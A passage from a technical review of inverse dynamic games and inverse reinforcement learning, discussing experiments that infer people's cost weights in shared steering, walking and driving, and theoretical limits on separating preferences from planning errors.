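The last three rows would show up as poor fit, because no single weight explains both rounds. The limit stays at 0.3 while everything else doubles, and under learning and signalling the players change between rounds. The slip, the discounting and the lasting misunderstanding all scale with the distance, so every further round would give the same wrong weight.

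Letting player 1 push alone reveals the misunderstanding, because player 1 pushes by 0.5 when the inferred weight predicts 0.75. The same test doesn't reveal the slip, because player 1 pushes by 0.45, exactly as a weight of 0.82 predicts. A gear that doubles the effect of the push would reveal the slip, but only by a small difference, with a push of 0.36 instead of the predicted 0.38.

A poor fit also doesn't show what caused it. In the Aachen footage, adding more sensor noise hardly changed the path error, with or without estimated foresight. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* takes this as a sign that most of the error comes from the model. The researchers mainly suspect the open-loop assumption, since people react to each other as they go, and think missing cost terms matter less, but they did not fit a feedback model to check. Wrong beliefs about other road users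 could produce a similar misfit, and an observer who made the wrong correction to the model might still see the error fall.

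## Do the methods recover the goals of real people?

Researchers know the true cost weights of simulated drivers, such as those in the merging tests of *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, but not those of real drivers. Studies of people therefore mostly test whether the inferred costs reproduce or predict motion, which they can do even if they differ from people's actual costs.

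### Two people steering together

Inga Charaja's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Inverse Dynamic Game Methods for Identification of Cooperative System Behavior*, describes a human counterpart of the pushing example. Fifty-two people worked in pairs. Each person held a steering wheel, and motors coupled the two wheels so that they turned almost together. A curtain separated the partners, who were not supposed to speak. Both saw the same target line on a screen and were told to follow it as well as they could. The analysis used four seconds in which the target jumped between the centre and 120 degrees to either side.

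The model was a linear-quadratic game with feedback play. Each person's cost function combined squared steering error with squared torque, so the unknown weights described how that person traded accuracy against effort. Inga Charaja fitted the weights in three ways. The table gives the median normalised sum of absolute errors across the 26 pairs and the average computing time.

| Method | Error in wheel angle and speed | Error in torques | Time |
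|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies first, then costs | 127 | 167 | 0.04 s |
| Maximum entropy | 101 | 173 | 4.6 s |
| Search that re-solves the game | 90 | 144 | 292 s |

These errors are large. In the thesis's simulated feedback games, the same measure for the state stayed below 5 even with heavy noise, although those were different games. The errors above also come from the same four seconds of data that the methods were fitted to, so they measure only how well the methods reproduce that data.

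In one pair, the maximum-entropy method attributed almost none of the steering to the first person and too much to the second. It still predicted the wheel angle as well as the slow search did, because the wheel responds to the sum of the torques. In another pair, one person turned the wheel away from the target for about a second while the partner compensated. Inga Charaja puts this down to people partly disobeying their instructions, which a model of rational players can't represent. The assumption that the wheels were perfectly coupled may also have caused errors. Charaja concludes that the model was too inaccurate to support reliable conclusions about how people cooperate.

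On this task, the game model did only slightly better than a non-game model that treated the partner's force as an outside disturbance. The thesis did not compare the inferred weights with any independent measure. The target in the cost function came from the instructions, so the fit couldn't confirm that people wanted to follow it. A better check would be to tell one partner to save effort, or to pay people by a known formula, and see whether the inferred weights change accordingly.

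Other studies of shared steering pair a person with a machine. In *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model*, Na and Cole (2022) fitted models to the steering of six people who shared control with an automated controller in a driving simulator. Their game-theoretic model fitted three of the drivers significantly better than a conventional optimal-control model did, and the other three equally well. The sample is small, and fitting errors can't show whether the model's parameters match the drivers' actual priorities.

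People also adapt to the machine. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (Varga, 2024) argues that identifying the person without considering the automation often leads to a badly designed controller, and proposes updating both during the task. *Online Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games Applied to Human Behavior Identification* (Inga, Creutz and Hohmann, 2021) also moves the estimation online. The more recent *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) tests its controller only on simulated humans.

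### Walkers and drivers

In *Understanding Human Avoidance Behavior*, Turnwald, Althoff and colleagues (2016) recorded people walking past each other and tested whether Nash equilibria matched the routes they chose. The researchers tried simultaneous and sequential games, each with five cost functions from earlier literature. The game models reproduced people's decisions more accurately than a model that predicted each person individually. This supports the idea that walkers take each other's choices into account, but the study doesn't test inferred weights, because the researchers didn't infer any.

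The strongest predictors in traffic are neural networks, and recent work adds a game-solving layer to them. *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control* (Diehl, Klosek and colleagues, 2023) trains a network that takes the cars' recent paths and a map as input and outputs each driver's goal and cost weights. The game-solving layer then uses these to compute the cars' joint paths. The network proposes several sets of goals and weights, for example one in which the merging car goes first and one in which it waits. Adding the game-solving layer improved the predictions of several networks on two simulated and two real driving datasets.

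To keep the game fast to solve, Diehl and colleagues assume that any two drivers put the same cost on being close to each other. With two drivers and one closeness term, this is only a choice of units, since multiplying a driver's whole cost function by a positive constant doesn't change which actions are best for that driver. The assumption becomes a real restriction with three drivers. For example, if three drivers on a roundabout each mind closeness to the car ahead twice as much as closeness to the car behind, no rescaling makes their weights symmetric, so the model has to fit their behavior in some other way.

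*NashFormer* (Lidard, So and colleagues, 2023) uses a game during training to make a network predict more varied outcomes. Suppose a car yields at a junction with 95% probability. A predictor allowed two guesses may return two near-copies of that outcome and leave out the dangerous one, in which the car doesn't yield. NashFormer groups its guesses by the nearest local equilibrium and learns to cover more of the groups. On the interactive part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recorded traffic, it covered 33% more potential interactions than a baseline.

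Both results are good evidence that game-theoretic modeling helps with prediction, but weak evidence about what drivers want, because recorded traffic doesn't include the drivers' own accounts of their goals. The recordings of pedestrians and cars in Aachen come closest to an independent check, because the researchers could compare inferred destinations with where people were last seen. But this comparison tests only where people were going, not how much they minded delay, effort or a near miss.

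### What an agent wants and how well it plans

The person who turned the wheel the wrong way might have misread the screen, reacted slowly, or wanted to tease their partner. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that no amount of behaviour can establish which explanation is correct without further assumptions.

They split an agent into two parts. The reward $R$ is what it wants, and the *planner* $p$ is whatever turns wants into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour $\pi$, so any pair with

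$$p(R) = \pi$$

is a possible explanation. For every reward there is a planner that makes the equation true, if only one that ignores the reward and does $\pi$ regardless. The behaviour therefore rules out no reward at all.

Players with opposite objectives can behave identically in the pushing example. In the one-move game, player A has weights of 1 on the cart's position and on effort, and picks −0.4, the push with the lowest cost. Player B has the opposite objective, preferring the cart far from the mark and more effort to less, but it always picks the push that is worst by its own standards, which is also −0.4. The two push alike from every starting point, with every partner and with every gear. The earlier experiments for separating candidate weights cannot distinguish them, because each relied on the players minimising their costs.

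Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward. Since behaviour alone excludes no reward, the helper can't rule out a loss that large.

Player B is absurd, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. No explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour. Some bad explanations come close to that minimum:

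- The agent wants nothing and simply does what it does.
- The agent gets a reward for each action it takes, just for taking it, and greedily collects these rewards.
- The agent has the reverse of those rewards and greedily avoids them.

In practice, Lidard and colleagues use a version of the greedy explanation, fitting an agent's utility for an action as the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. This is fine for prediction, but it doesn't explain the behaviour, because any behaviour has such a utility.

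A program for player B is hardly longer than one for player A, since it only adds two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a goal from its opposite in any programming language where reversing signs is easy. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is longer than the bad ones, because it has to encode exactly how biased people are in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for goods, and apparently more for chocolate than for wine. This second claim is a conjecture that they support with examples, and the argument about opposite goals doesn't depend on it.

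### Assumptions that break the tie

Every method in the earlier sections infers goals by assuming something about the planner. The residual method assumes very little. Its equations require the slope of the cost to be zero, which is true at the worst push as well as the best. The equations still hold when the sign of every weight and costate is reversed, so they don't distinguish player A from player B. The method separates the two players only through its convention of fixing one weight at +1.

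Perfect planning is a strong assumption, and inferring people's goals may only require a limit on how badly they plan. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the observer knows an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. The observer rules out every reward under which any demonstrator would exceed their bound, and keeps the rest.

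In the one-move pushing example, let player 1's effort weight be 1 and suppose its cost is always within 0.005 of the lowest it could reach. If player 1 pushes by 0.4 while player 2 pushes by 0.2, then $Q_1$ lies between 0.68 and 1.39. In another round, player 2 doesn't push, and player 1 pushes by 0.45 when 0.5 would be best. That round alone puts $Q_1$ between 0.59 and 1.08. Together, the two rounds narrow the range to between 0.68 and 1.08, which includes the true value of 1. The assumption about cost rules out player B from the start, because player B is far from the best result by its own standards.

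Kim and colleagues prove that the set can shrink to the right rewards even if nobody's planning is close to optimal, provided the demonstrations are varied enough. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy estimates stay wrong by a fixed amount, because the method tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often. But the bound has to be true. If the observer in the pushing example claims 0.001 instead of 0.005, the second round gives a range of 0.71 to 0.93, which leaves out the true value. The bound can't come from the behaviour alone, so someone has to judge how well people plan. The observer also needs another rule for choosing within the set, because a reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour equally good and so always stays in the set.

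An observer can also assume the goal is known and infer how the person plans. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues assume that the human and the robot share a known cost, and prepare a short list of ways the human might reason. In the simplest, the human ignores the robot. In the others, the human responds to a robot that expects a simpler human. During the task, the robot compares the observed motion with each candidate's prediction and updates the candidates' probabilities. This approach is sensible when the task determines the goal, as in holding an arm steady, but it can't reveal that the human wants something else.

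Restricting the list of cost terms also helps. Requiring every weight to be positive, for example, rules out player B's objective. But a missing term distorts the rest. Inga Charaja tested this in a simulated three-player game with four state terms per player and perfect data. With all the terms included, the error in the state was below 0.03 for each method. Leaving out one true term raised it to between 11 and 38. A restricted list also doesn't resolve milder confusions, such as that between a player with a weight of 1 whose grip slips and a player with a weight of 0.82 who pushes perfectly, because it allows both.

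That leaves evidence from outside the task, such as instructions, payments and what people say they want. Speech is behaviour too, and player B could be lying consistently, so the observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say. This seems a safer assumption than that they steer optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that even people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. They find it more encouraging that people routinely judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Those judgements must depend on shared assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest finding the smallest sufficient set.

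### Small errors in the model of behaviour

A nearly correct assumption about how people plan often fails to give a nearly correct reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as well known that the standard assumptions, perfect or noisy optimisation, are wrong in most applications. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the reward exceeds a given threshold, and conclude that very mild departures can cause very large errors.

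For example, suppose a person is indifferent to a loan that pays 95 now and costs 100 next year, because the person discounts a year by a factor of 0.95. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.94 values the repayment at only 94, so the loan looks like a gain of 1. To explain the person's indifference, the observer has to infer a hidden dislike of borrowing worth 1. If the person is also indifferent to a loan a thousand times larger, the same 0.01 error in the discount factor leads the observer to infer a dislike worth 1,000.

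Misspecification is separate from *partial identifiability*, where several rewards fit the behaviour even under the correct model, as with the solution sets described earlier. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the two together because they interact. The true reward can vary in ways that don't affect behaviour, but under a slightly wrong model those variations are no longer harmless. Researchers have tried to reduce misspecification by adding known biases to the model by hand or by learning the planner from data. The argument about planners and rewards also applies to a learned planner, so that approach still needs an assumption or outside evidence.

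### Which of these results hold for games?

All of this theory is about one agent, but each player in a feedback game also faces a one-agent problem once the other players' rules are fixed.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to each player separately, because reversing both a player's goal and its planning leaves its rule for choosing actions unchanged, and the other players respond only to that rule. With $N$ players, the same behaviour therefore fits at least $2^N$ combinations of goals. Requiring a Nash equilibrium removes the reversed versions, but only by assuming that every player plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann assume finitely many states and actions. Driving doesn't meet that assumption, but reversing the signs works there too.

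The warning from Skalse and Abate carries over to games in a limited sense, because a one-agent problem is a game in which nobody else acts, so a general method for games inherits every failure of the one-agent case. Their exact conditions may not carry over, because in a game the observer also has to estimate the other players' rules, and can be wrong about the type of equilibrium or about what the players believe of each other. No one has shown in general how large an error in the estimated costs these mistakes can produce. Two examples of such errors are the 7% bias from fitting feedback players with an open-loop model and the leader whose objective disappeared altogether.

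The guarantees of Kim and colleagues carry over least, because they require all the demonstrators to act in the same environment, and players with different partners are in different environments. The guarantees still apply to one player whose partners all follow the same fixed rule, if the states and actions are finite. They haven't been shown to hold for several players who adapt to one another.

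### Predicting people and serving them

A robot that only has to avoid a car can rely on a good forecast. A system that acts on someone's behalf needs to distinguish the person's preferences from their mistakes, because it should respect the preferences and correct the mistakes. For example, the forecast of player 1's push is the same whether their grip slips by a tenth or they care less about the cart, but a powered handle should add the missing force only if the grip slips.

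The continuous-time cart shows how a small habit can lead to harmful help. Take the considerate player, with a weight of 2 on the cart's distance, 1 on its own effort and 1 on its partner's effort. Suppose that with anyone except its usual partner it holds back a little, pushing 5% less than would suit it best. An observer who assumes perfect planning watches it with its usual partner, who pushes at rate 1, and with a slightly stronger stranger, who pushes at rate 1.1. The equations from the two pairings are

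$$Q_1 + r = 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q_1 + 1.21\,r = 3.00,$$

so the observer infers that $Q_1$ is about 2.99 and $r$ about 0.01. A considerate player now looks selfish, and the inferred weights fit both pairings exactly. The table shows what happens when the partner pushes much harder. Costs are for a cart that starts one unit from the mark.

| Partner's rate | Player 1's actual rate | Predicted rate | Player 1's actual cost | Predicted cost |
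|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (usual partner, observed) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 (stranger, observed) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 (stranger, not observed) | 1.10 | 0.65 | 1.16 | 0.65 |

A system meant to help player 1, and able to set how hard the partner pushes, would predict that doubling the partner's push cuts player 1's cost by a third. Doubling it would instead raise the cost by 16%, because player 1 strongly dislikes seeing the partner strain. The observer could not have discovered this mistake by predicting player 1's pushes in the two observed pairings, because those forecasts were perfect.

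Traffic footage and laboratory tasks both cover only the situations people usually get into. A system that acts for people changes those situations, and it will tend to choose the changes that score best under its inferred costs. If those costs are wrong, the system favours options whose benefits are overstated. Armstrong and Mindermann add a more worrying case, in which the system pushes people into situations where they act badly by their own standards. A system that treated every action as a preference would count the result as a success.

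In the cart example, more hours with the same two partners would only make the observer more confident in the wrong weights. Asking player 1 whether the partner should work harder would probably reveal the mistake at once.
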